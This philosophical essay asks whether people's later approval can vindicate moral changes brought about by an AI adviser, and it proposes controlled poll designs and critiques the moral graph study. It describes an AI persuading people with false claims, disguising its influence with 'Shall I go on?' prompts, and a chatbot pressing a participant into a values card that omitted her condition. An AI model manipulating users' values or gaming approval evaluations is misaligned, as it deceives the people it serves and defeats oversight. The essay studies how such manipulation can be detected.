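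Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* defends a moderate foundationalism, on which some beliefs have justification that doesn't come from other beliefs. Likelihood ratios suggest why something like this may be needed. Suppose someone has 20 moral judgments that fit together perfectly, but would have been just as likely to hold each one, independently of the others, if it were false. Each judgment then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all 20 combined. If each had a ratio of even 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 38. So agreement among judgments can greatly strengthen the evidence if each provides a little, but it can't help if none provides any. Alston noticed a related problem for coherentists. If they want to show that coherent beliefs are likely to be true, then on their own theory they can say only that this claim coheres with the rest of what they believe.

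Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath brought this kind of objection into ethics in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He is calm, confident and well informed, and he adjusts his principles and judgments to fit each other. If that belief is central enough to his outlook, he will still hold it when he has finished. Although he has followed the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, it would be odd to say that his belief is now justified.

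One reply is that the method's own rules limit which moralities can pass it. Random killing would frighten people, and frightened people can't form considered judgments, so a morality that required it would interfere with the method meant to support it. This may rule out such a morality, but people can hold many other bad moral views calmly. A childless bachelor with nothing to gain could believe that children born outside marriage deserve less than others, and build a coherent set of principles around that belief.

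Other defenders say that the bachelor must also consider the best arguments for rival views, or that some of his starting judgments must be credible in their own right. The first requirement is sensible, and many people would change their minds after hearing those arguments, but the bachelor might not. The second excludes bad starting points, but defenders who adopt it concede Kelly and McGrath's objection. If people have to start from judgments they are already justified in holding, much of the justification comes from something other than equilibrium.

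So the adviser could leave 100 people in reflective equilibrium with the view that children owe their parents nothing, and another 100 with the opposite view. All 200 might have reflected carefully and resolved every inconsistency.

### Who trained the inspectors

Neurath's sailors keep most of the ship in place while they replace a plank, and they can judge the new plank by what they already know about wood. If one shipwright supplied all the new planks and also trained the sailors who inspect them, their inspection would be a less independent check on the planks.

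Suppose ten in every 100 planks are unsound. Inspectors who learned their trade elsewhere pass every sound plank and catch eight of the ten bad ones, so they pass 92 planks, including two that will rot. Now suppose the shipwright chose the ten bad planks because he wrongly believes a certain soft wood is durable. If he has taught the inspectors the same thing, they will pass all 100. The approval rate rises from 92% to 100%, even though the ship now has ten bad planks instead of two.

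The shipwright may be perfectly honest, and he doesn't have to replace much of the ship, because the inspectors will also apply what he taught them to the old planks. Changing a few of someone's moral views may therefore matter less than changing what she counts as a good reason. The respondent who now thinks that unrequested gifts create no debts has changed one view. If she has also learned to dismiss every pang of guilt as conditioning, she has a new way of judging all her other views.

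Most moral changes in history were shaped by many people who disagreed with one another. Preachers, judges, novelists and widows all had some effect on what people thought of duelling, and none of them taught everyone who would later judge the result. This is a better reason to trust our approval of such changes than the fact that we have no other standards to use. It also explains why outsiders are seldom impressed when the citizens of a dictatorship approve of it. A government that runs the schools, the newspapers and the courts shapes both its citizens' values and the standards they use to judge those values.

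An adviser that has talked to 100 people for an evening is nothing like such a government, since their families and friends had decades to influence them first. A single system that millions of people had consulted since childhood would be a closer comparison.

Even badly trained inspectors will notice a rotten plank in a boat when water comes through it, because the leak doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Philosophers dispute whether anything in ethics provides a similar check on moral beliefs. Some of those who think nothing does also think no such check is needed.

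### If approval made a view right

Constructivists hold that a moral claim is true because people would accept it under suitable conditions, not because it describes something independent of what anyone thinks. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. If some theory of this kind is correct, the right sort of approval might be what makes a moral change an improvement, rather than just evidence that it was one.

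Jokes are a helpful comparison. A joke is plausibly funny because people find it funny, and it would be strange to suggest that everyone might always be wrong about it. But laughter doesn't show that a joke is funny if the audience has been breathing laughing gas. Whether laughter counts depends on the conditions under which people laugh, and a constructivist about morals likewise has to say which conditions are suitable for moral judgement.

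If any approval were enough, the adviser could make a view right by persuading people of it. It could then make the opposite view right by persuading the other 100, so constructivists need to restrict which approval counts.

Those who want later endorsement to validate a moral change might try conditions that involve no moral judgment: the people concerned know the relevant facts, have had time to think, and have not been lied to. But two people could meet these conditions and still disagree, because they began with different values or heard the arguments in a different order. Sharon Street accepts this consequence. On her version of constructivism, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values. She grants that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would have reason to do it, which most people would take as an objection to her view.

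Moral conditions would exclude Caligula. Scanlon's principles are those that nobody could *reasonably* reject, and other constructivists might require that nobody has manipulated the people whose approval counts. But somebody then has to use moral judgment to decide what is reasonable and what is manipulation. For example, they might have to decide whether a father who weeps on the phone is pressuring his daughter or telling her something she ought to know. That judgment comes from the same history as our other moral judgments.

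Constructivism therefore makes questions about the adviser's methods more pressing, since approval given in the wrong conditions would have no authority. The 100 respondents might have been in suitable conditions when they said "better", but the poll had no question about this.

### Being wrong for good

Simon Blackburn reaches a similar difficulty from another direction. As an expressivist, he thinks that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval of cruelty, and do not describe facts. He also wants expressivists to be able to talk about moral truth and error as other people do, a project he calls quasi-realism. So he needs to explain what people mean when they say "I think this is wrong, but I might be mistaken". According to *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), his standard answer is that they worry that some improving change, such as learning more or becoming more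 sympathetic, would lead them to abandon the view.

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this account works for ordinary mistakes but not for the deepest ones. A person's moral view is stable if she would keep it through every change she would regard as an improvement. I can think that someone else's stable view is wrong. Caligula might learn every fact and think with perfect clarity, and still see no reason to stop torturing people. But if my being mistaken just means that some improvement would change my mind, then my own stable views can't be mistaken. The account therefore implies that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but I can't, which makes it suspect.

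Blackburn replied in 2009 that quasi-realism gives nobody such a guarantee. He was explaining what people do when they worry about their moral views, not defining moral error, and he need not accept that whatever would survive his own improvements must be true. An expressivist can add that "improvement" means a change that really is for the better, and that I may be a poor judge of which changes those are. This restores the possibility that I am fundamentally wrong. But it is less clear what I would be worrying about if no improvement I could recognise would ever show me the mistake.

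*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's charge as one of smugness, and suggests that we can make the charge less serious by thinking about smugness as a vice. This suggestion has some merit, because a person who can't describe how her deepest views might be wrong can still listen to people who reject them.

The daughter whom the adviser persuaded has a practical version of this problem, whether or not she accepts expressivism. She can ask herself whether she would change her mind if she knew more or had a long talk with her father. But suppose the adviser has also convinced her that her father's side of the story is emotional blackmail, and that giving in to it would be a relapse. She would then regard a change of mind after that talk as a loss of nerve. Her view would therefore be just as stable if it were false. A moral realist, who thinks there is a fact about what children owe their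 parents, can say that she may be wrong about it, but realism doesn't give her a way to find out. She might do better to ask her brother, who has never used the adviser and visits their father every Sunday.

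## Checks that could show an endorsed change to be a mistake

The persuaded daughter's brother isn't neutral either, since he grew up in the same house and may resent doing all the visiting. But the adviser didn't cause his mistakes, so if it has misled his sister, he probably doesn't share her mistake. Someone with moral opinions can provide a useful check on her new view, as long as the check is independent of the adviser and could count against the view. Some philosophers look for such a check in how the change came about, and others in whether the new view can explain where the old one failed.

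### Who was missing from the debate

John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in his twenties. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He looked back on it in horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

Newton sincerely endorsed the change in his views, and few people today would disagree with him. But the abolition movement helped form the conscience with which he judged his earlier self. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who opens a lecture on British abolition with his story, wants better evidence than his horror. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) quotes her asking how we can know, "in a non-question-begging way", that our morals have improved.

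Anderson answers by examining how people had reasoned about slavery. Powerful people dominated the debate and excluded those with less power. They could ignore inconvenient opinions or make the people who held them sound unreasonable, and they easily mistook their own opinions for what was natural or obvious. Abolitionists made them listen to people they had ignored, including formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano. On Anderson's account, a moral change gains support when it comes from correcting a bias like this. We can often identify such a bias without first deciding the moral question. For example, we can tell that a judge is biased if he owns shares in one of the two companies before him, even if we don't know which company is in the right.

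Blunden and Lane compare this approach with medical research. Doctors may see the recovery they hope to see, so they trust a drug more if it has passed a blinded trial. They also run long trials to detect side effects. Anderson's counterpart to a long trial is an "experiment in living", in which people try out a moral practice to find out what it is like to live with. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) discusses the systems of free labour that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried after slavery. She argues that such experiments correct bias better when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. In Jamaica, for example, a planter might have called free labour a failure because the sugar crop shrank, while a family that had left his fields to farm its own plot might have called it a success.

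By this standard, the adviser's original poll should have included the parents, who would go without care. The grown children save money and time by believing that they owe their parents no care. This suggests that the conversations may have strengthened a bias rather than corrected one, though it doesn't show that the new view is false.

A persuader can fake this check by inventing or exaggerating a bias. The adviser might tell people that parents made up the duty of care to get free nursing in old age. Almost every moral view benefits somebody, so naming the beneficiary proves little. British abolition had supporters in growing manufacturing towns who had no money in sugar, and they had less to lose by opposing slavery than a planter did. To show that an interest distorted people's reasoning, we need more specific evidence, for instance that they silenced witnesses or changed their minds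 when their interests changed.

Blunden and Lane's main objection is that the check assumes one of the values it is meant to test. Anderson treats giving equal weight to everyone affected as good method, like blinding a trial. Blunden and Lane argue that it depends on moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral status simply because they are human. Universalism became widely accepted only recently, so it is one of the changes that need checking. A slaveholder who thought enslaved people's opinions counted for little would not have agreed that leaving them out biased the debate. In an interview with the Prindle Institute, Anderson says she takes a broadly contractualist view of what people owe each other, which is also a substantive moral position. Fuerstein, in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises a similar worry about the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's definition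 of progress as a kind of learning process. He thinks the idea of progress can't be separated from certain liberal commitments.

I think the objection is correct but weakens the check less than it seems to. Slaveholders often said the people they enslaved were contented. An enslaved man's testimony is evidence against that claim even for someone who thinks his suffering matters less than a planter's. So the check can correct factual errors in a moral dispute without assuming equality, but it can't settle how much each person's suffering should count.

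Blunden and Lane try to support universalism in another way. They argue that it helps large numbers of strangers cooperate, and does so best when people believe in it for its own sake. They offer this as a reason for confidence in universalism, not as a moral justification of it. The distinction matters because the adviser could make a similar case for its view of parents. A society might well become richer if grown children felt free to move wherever the work was, but some of their parents might still have a legitimate complaint.

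### Room to turn back

The AI researcher Nora Ammann proposes checking how much control a person had over the change. In her example, Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann thinks we can object to what happened to Elsa without having any opinion about jazz. Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it at any point, but the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Ammann calls changes like Daniel's legitimate. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it, falls somewhere in between.

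To apply this check to the adviser, we would ask whether people wanted to discuss their parents at all, could hear the other side, and could take a week to think. If not, we should give their approval less weight. But passing the check doesn't show that the new view is right, and Ammann doesn't suggest that it does. Daniel could just as freely have developed contempt for people who like pop music. A good change can also fail the check. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war.

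An adviser could make its influence look legitimate by asking "Shall I go on?" after every flattering paragraph. People would choose each step and might later remember the whole conversation as their own idea. A developer can test for this by making it easier for some users to leave or object, then comparing them with other users. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* recommends such a comparison for systems that interpret people's feelings. If people who can delay or reject an interpretation move towards it less, the difference indicates how much of the agreement the system induced.

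Ammann's check also relies on a value, self-determination. Some communities think a young person should absorb the judgment of her elders, and they might prefer a patient teacher to Daniel's solitary experiments. Ammann, drawing on Kant, Rawls and Mill, replies that anyone who wants to be free to revise her own values should want the same freedom for others. This is a good argument for people who already want that freedom. But the adviser may have taught its respondents to value independence in the same conversation in which it told them they owed their parents nothing. If so, they would be approving of the process by a standard they learned from it.

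Ammann suggests a further check that is harder to fake, which is to ask whether a respondent now notices more or fewer of the facts that might count against her new view. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people who adopt a simple measure of what they care about begin to overlook whatever the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades, for example, may stop noticing whether they are curious. Ammann worries that this makes it harder for people to discover mistakes in their values. If the respondent used to remember which of her father's friends had died, and now knows only that she never agreed to look after him, that is some reason for concern.

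### Explaining where the old view failed

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor held that people can reason about values by arguing that a move from one view to another removed a confusion or an oversight, without measuring both views against an ultimate standard. In an example like one he used, a person walks into a room, sees something so odd that they rub their eyes, and looks again more carefully. They trust the second look over the first because they took care to correct for a mistake, and they don't need a third look to decide between them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes Taylor's term "epistemic gain" for such a move.

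Alasdair MacIntyre developed a related idea in a 1977 paper on crises in people's beliefs. One of his examples is a man who thinks his employers value him until they suddenly dismiss him. The man needs a new account of the past few years that explains both why they dismissed him and why he had reasonably felt safe. MacIntyre thought that scientific theories replace one another in much the same way. Galileo's physics could explain why earlier physicists had got stuck, which their theories could not do for his.

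The respondents could apply this test to their old and new views of parents. People who believe that children owe care in return for being raised often have trouble with a daughter whose father beat her. He raised her, yet few people want to say that she must now nurse him. The adviser's view explains the difficulty, because if nobody owes anything for being raised, she owes him nothing. But it has trouble explaining why a son who abandons a loving father seems to have done something wrong. A third view is that duties to parents grow out of the affection between parents and children, as duties to friends do. The philosopher Jane English defended a view of this kind in 1979. It can explain both cases and why each of the other views seemed plausible. By MacIntyre's standard, it may be an improvement on both views.

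But explanations of other people's mistakes are easy to produce. The adviser can say that the daughter believed in the duty only because her parents had conditioned her, and her father can say that she stopped believing in it because she was tired and a machine had flattered her. Each can explain away the other's view, so the test favours neither. The test works better if we count only failures that people recognised while they still held the old view. For example, many believers in the duty were already uneasy about the case of the violent father. A solution counts for much less if the adviser first had to persuade them that there was a problem.

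What counts as a failure also depends on people's values. A strict believer in the duty may accept that the beaten daughter must nurse her father, and see this as a hard truth rather than a problem for his view. Those who think their morality is an advance also need to explain how earlier people missed it, which Bernard Williams called giving a "theory of error". *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* observes that it isn't easy to say how so many people remained ignorant of moral truths that now seem nearly self-evident. Self-interest may explain why slaveholders defended slavery, but not why many people who gained nothing from it saw nothing wrong with it.

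### Running the poll again

Suppose the adviser's developer wants a poll that could produce an unfavourable result. It recruits 300 people who are undecided about what grown children owe their parents and randomly assigns them to three groups of 100. The adviser argues against the duty with one group, argues for it with another, and talks about gardening with the third.

Before the conversations, everyone writes down what would count as seeing the matter better and what would make them suspect they had gone wrong. Someone might write, "I'd worry if I stopped caring whether he was lonely." The developer also has to say in advance which results will count against the adviser. One reason for such precautions is response-shift bias, which psychologists know from evaluating training courses. After a course on listening, a woman may rate herself lower than before because she now knows what good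 listening involves. Researchers sometimes deal with this by asking people to re-rate their earlier selves by their new standard, on the assumption that the course improved it. In the adviser's poll, the developer needs to find out, among other things, whether the standard has improved.

A respondent who violates her original criteria hasn't necessarily gone wrong, because she may have come to see that they were bad. But her answers are a reason to look at her case more closely.

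The gardening group shows how people's views would have developed without the adviser's arguments, much like the no-AI baseline in the formal model of changing values. People tend to think they have grown wiser, whatever they have been doing. If 60% of this group say that they now see the question about parents better, the adviser's arguments can't fully explain a figure of 95% among people who heard them. The comparison measures the adviser's influence on people's answers, but not whether that influence was good. The developer could learn more by having the adviser give some people only its conclusion and others its reasons as well, since the earlier experiments on moral advice suggest that the reasons may make little difference.

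The poll also needs judges who know the arguments on both sides but have never talked to the adviser. Each respondent explains her view in writing before the conversation and again afterwards. The judges read the two explanations unlabelled and in random order, and say which shows a better understanding. If they choose the later one about half the time, the adviser has added nothing they can detect. If they choose it 80% of the time in both persuaded groups, respondents may have learned something from a new argument, or they may only have picked up the adviser's fluent way of talking. In either case, we couldn't infer from the result what children owe their parents. The panel of judges should include elderly parents as well as grown children, for the reason Anderson gives.

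Near the end, the developer tells respondents what the adviser was trying to do, which of its claims were false, and that it argued the opposite to somebody else. The developer asks half of them for their verdict before this disclosure and half after. If 95% approve before and 60% after, much of the approval probably depended on not knowing these things, though some people may disapprove just because they are annoyed. If the two figures are the same, people may have good reasons for their new view, or they may be defending a view they have become used to.

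The original poll waited a month but didn't ask people to stay away from the adviser. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* points out that a new questionnaire is not an independent check on someone who has spent weeks interpreting herself with an AI's help. Six months without the adviser would give its charm time to fade and give people time to test the new view in their own lives, for example when a father has a fall and needs somebody to stay with him. But people also forget their old reasons in six months, and may arrange their lives around the new view. The developer should therefore ask them after one month as well, and show them what they wrote at the start.

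Some people will stop answering the poll. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in one group reply, and 66 of them say "better". The developer could report 94% approval, but the true figure could be anywhere from 66%, if the missing 30 would all have said "worse", to 96%, if they would all have said "better". An honest developer would report the whole range and how hard it tried to find those who left. It should also keep the answers out of the adviser's training, or the next version will learn to do well on the new poll too.

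### Persuading another group the other way

As in the earlier version of this comparison, 95% approval in both groups would give no information about which view is true. But the groups in that version might have differed from the start because their members began with opposite opinions, whereas here the developer has assigned undecided people at random.

Suppose instead that 95% of those who moved to "children owe nothing" approve, and only 40% of those who moved to "children owe care". It is tempting to treat these as the approval rates for good and bad changes. One endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of

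0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4

and would raise the probability that a change was good from 50% to about 70%. One "worse" would lower it to about 8%.

We can't tell from the poll, however, whether the first group made the good change. If children do owe care, 95% of people approved of a bad change and 40% of a good one. The ratio is then about 0.42, so an endorsement is evidence against the change. We can use the figure of 2.4 only if we assume that people approve more readily of changes for the better, which is part of what is in dispute.

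The gap in approval may have nothing to do with whether people really have a duty to their parents. Suppose 55% of people resent their parents and approve only of being released from the duty. Another 40% approve of whatever they have just come to believe, and the remaining 5% dislike having changed their minds. Approval will then be 95% among people who stop believing in the duty and 40% among those who start, whichever view is true.

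The developer could check for such leanings by repeating the poll with different people, such as elderly parents or people in Singapore, where the law lets parents claim maintenance from their grown children. If the gap reverses, it probably reflects people's interests or upbringing. If it stays about the same, local prejudice becomes a less likely explanation, although almost everyone may share some biases, such as a preference for less demanding views.

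This is probably the most informative part of the redesigned poll, but it could harm people. The developer tries to persuade at least 100 people of something false about their own families. Some of them may act on it, and a father who never agreed to take part may spend Christmas alone. Telling people the truth straight after the conversation would limit the harm, but the developer could then not find out what they would have thought six months later without the correction. Warning them beforehand that the adviser may argue either side is fairer, but the poll would then measure only how the adviser affects people who are on their guard.

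A less risky design lets everyone hear both sides and varies only the order. Nobody then spends six months having heard only one side, and the developer can see whether people end up with whichever view they heard last. The developer could also choose a lower-stakes question, such as whether it is wrong to reread a friend's old letters after a quarrel, but might then learn little about parents.

### The moral graph

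In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues tested a way of asking people which values are wiser. They interviewed 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and politics, about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult questions. In one, a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion, and in another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked each participant what she would pay attention to in such a situation. If she offered a slogan, it asked about choices she had made and what had mattered to her in making them. It turned her answers into a short "values card", which she could correct. GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser.

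If most of those asked said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the result a moral graph, and it had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow applied only in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values, so it can rank first even if few people proposed it.

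They based their definition of "wiser" on Taylor's epistemic gain and on related work by the philosopher Ruth Chang. One value is wiser than another, in a given context, if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other one. It may clarify what really mattered about the other value, or balance it against something else that matters. The moral graph is therefore a poll about the transition test, and it has some of the checks that the adviser's poll lacks:

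| Check | In the moral graph study |
|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | Yes, in the definition of "wiser" |
| Judges who haven't undergone the change | Yes, but GPT-4 interviewed them and wrote the stories |
| Uninfluenced comparison group | No. Other groups tried a rival survey method, which tested how fair people found each method |
| Disclosure of the influence | None reported |
| Delayed questioning | None reported. The process took a median of 15 minutes |
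| Dropouts counted | Partly. 97% of participants got as far as a values card |
| The same change argued in reverse | None reported |

The people who vote on an arrow are judging somebody else's change, which is an advantage over the adviser's respondents. Some evidence also suggests that the method can find knowledge a simple vote would miss. Among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. Anderson would probably approve of a method that gives more influence to people who have faced the decision. But this is one value on one question, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted it as expert knowledge because of who held it, without showing that it was right.

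GPT-4's part in the process is a larger problem. One Christian participant began by saying that abortion was murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people of other faiths to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was only about her own values, and she objected again. When it asked a third time, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The card omits that condition, so it doesn't quite express what she believed, though many people may prefer it.

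The stories have a similar bias. Before writing one, GPT-4 had to state what both values were "really about" and what the move had clarified, which presupposes that the move clarified something. In one example, a character realises that he wanted to instil discipline because he hoped to encourage achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity is a stronger motive for both. Participants agreed that the move from discipline to curiosity was a gain. But the opposite story is easy to write. A father encourages his son's curiosity, watches him abandon the guitar, the telescope and the chess club, and realises that he had always wanted the boy to have the satisfaction of finishing something. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people, and newer models can write more convincing ones than GPT-4 could.

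They also asked participants about the finished graph. Each participant saw her own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that they had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. Elsewhere in the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same 89% as people who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. The question doesn't support that stronger claim, because a participant could accept her value's position as fair and still think the voters were wrong.

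This matters because they hope to build on the result. They suggest that a superintelligent AI could add new values and arrows to the graph, and that people could check its work, since participants had accepted values that others judged wiser than their own. The AI would then be proposing a moral change, explaining why it was an improvement, and asking people whether they agreed, which is very close to the adviser's poll.

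Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper co-written by all three of the graph's creators. They warn that when an AI works from free-form text, users' satisfaction may reflect manipulation, "with no clear way to tell the difference". They hope that more structured descriptions of values will help, partly by requiring a new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an old one. But one way they distinguish a real change of values from drift or manipulation is by whether people would endorse it on reflection. They list how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

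The moral graph could at least make the opposite-direction test much easier to run, because its characters are fictional and no one would have to dissuade a real person from visiting their father. Half of the participants could read that a character became wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half that he became wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline. If most people in both halves agreed, the arrow between the two values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than anything people know about children.
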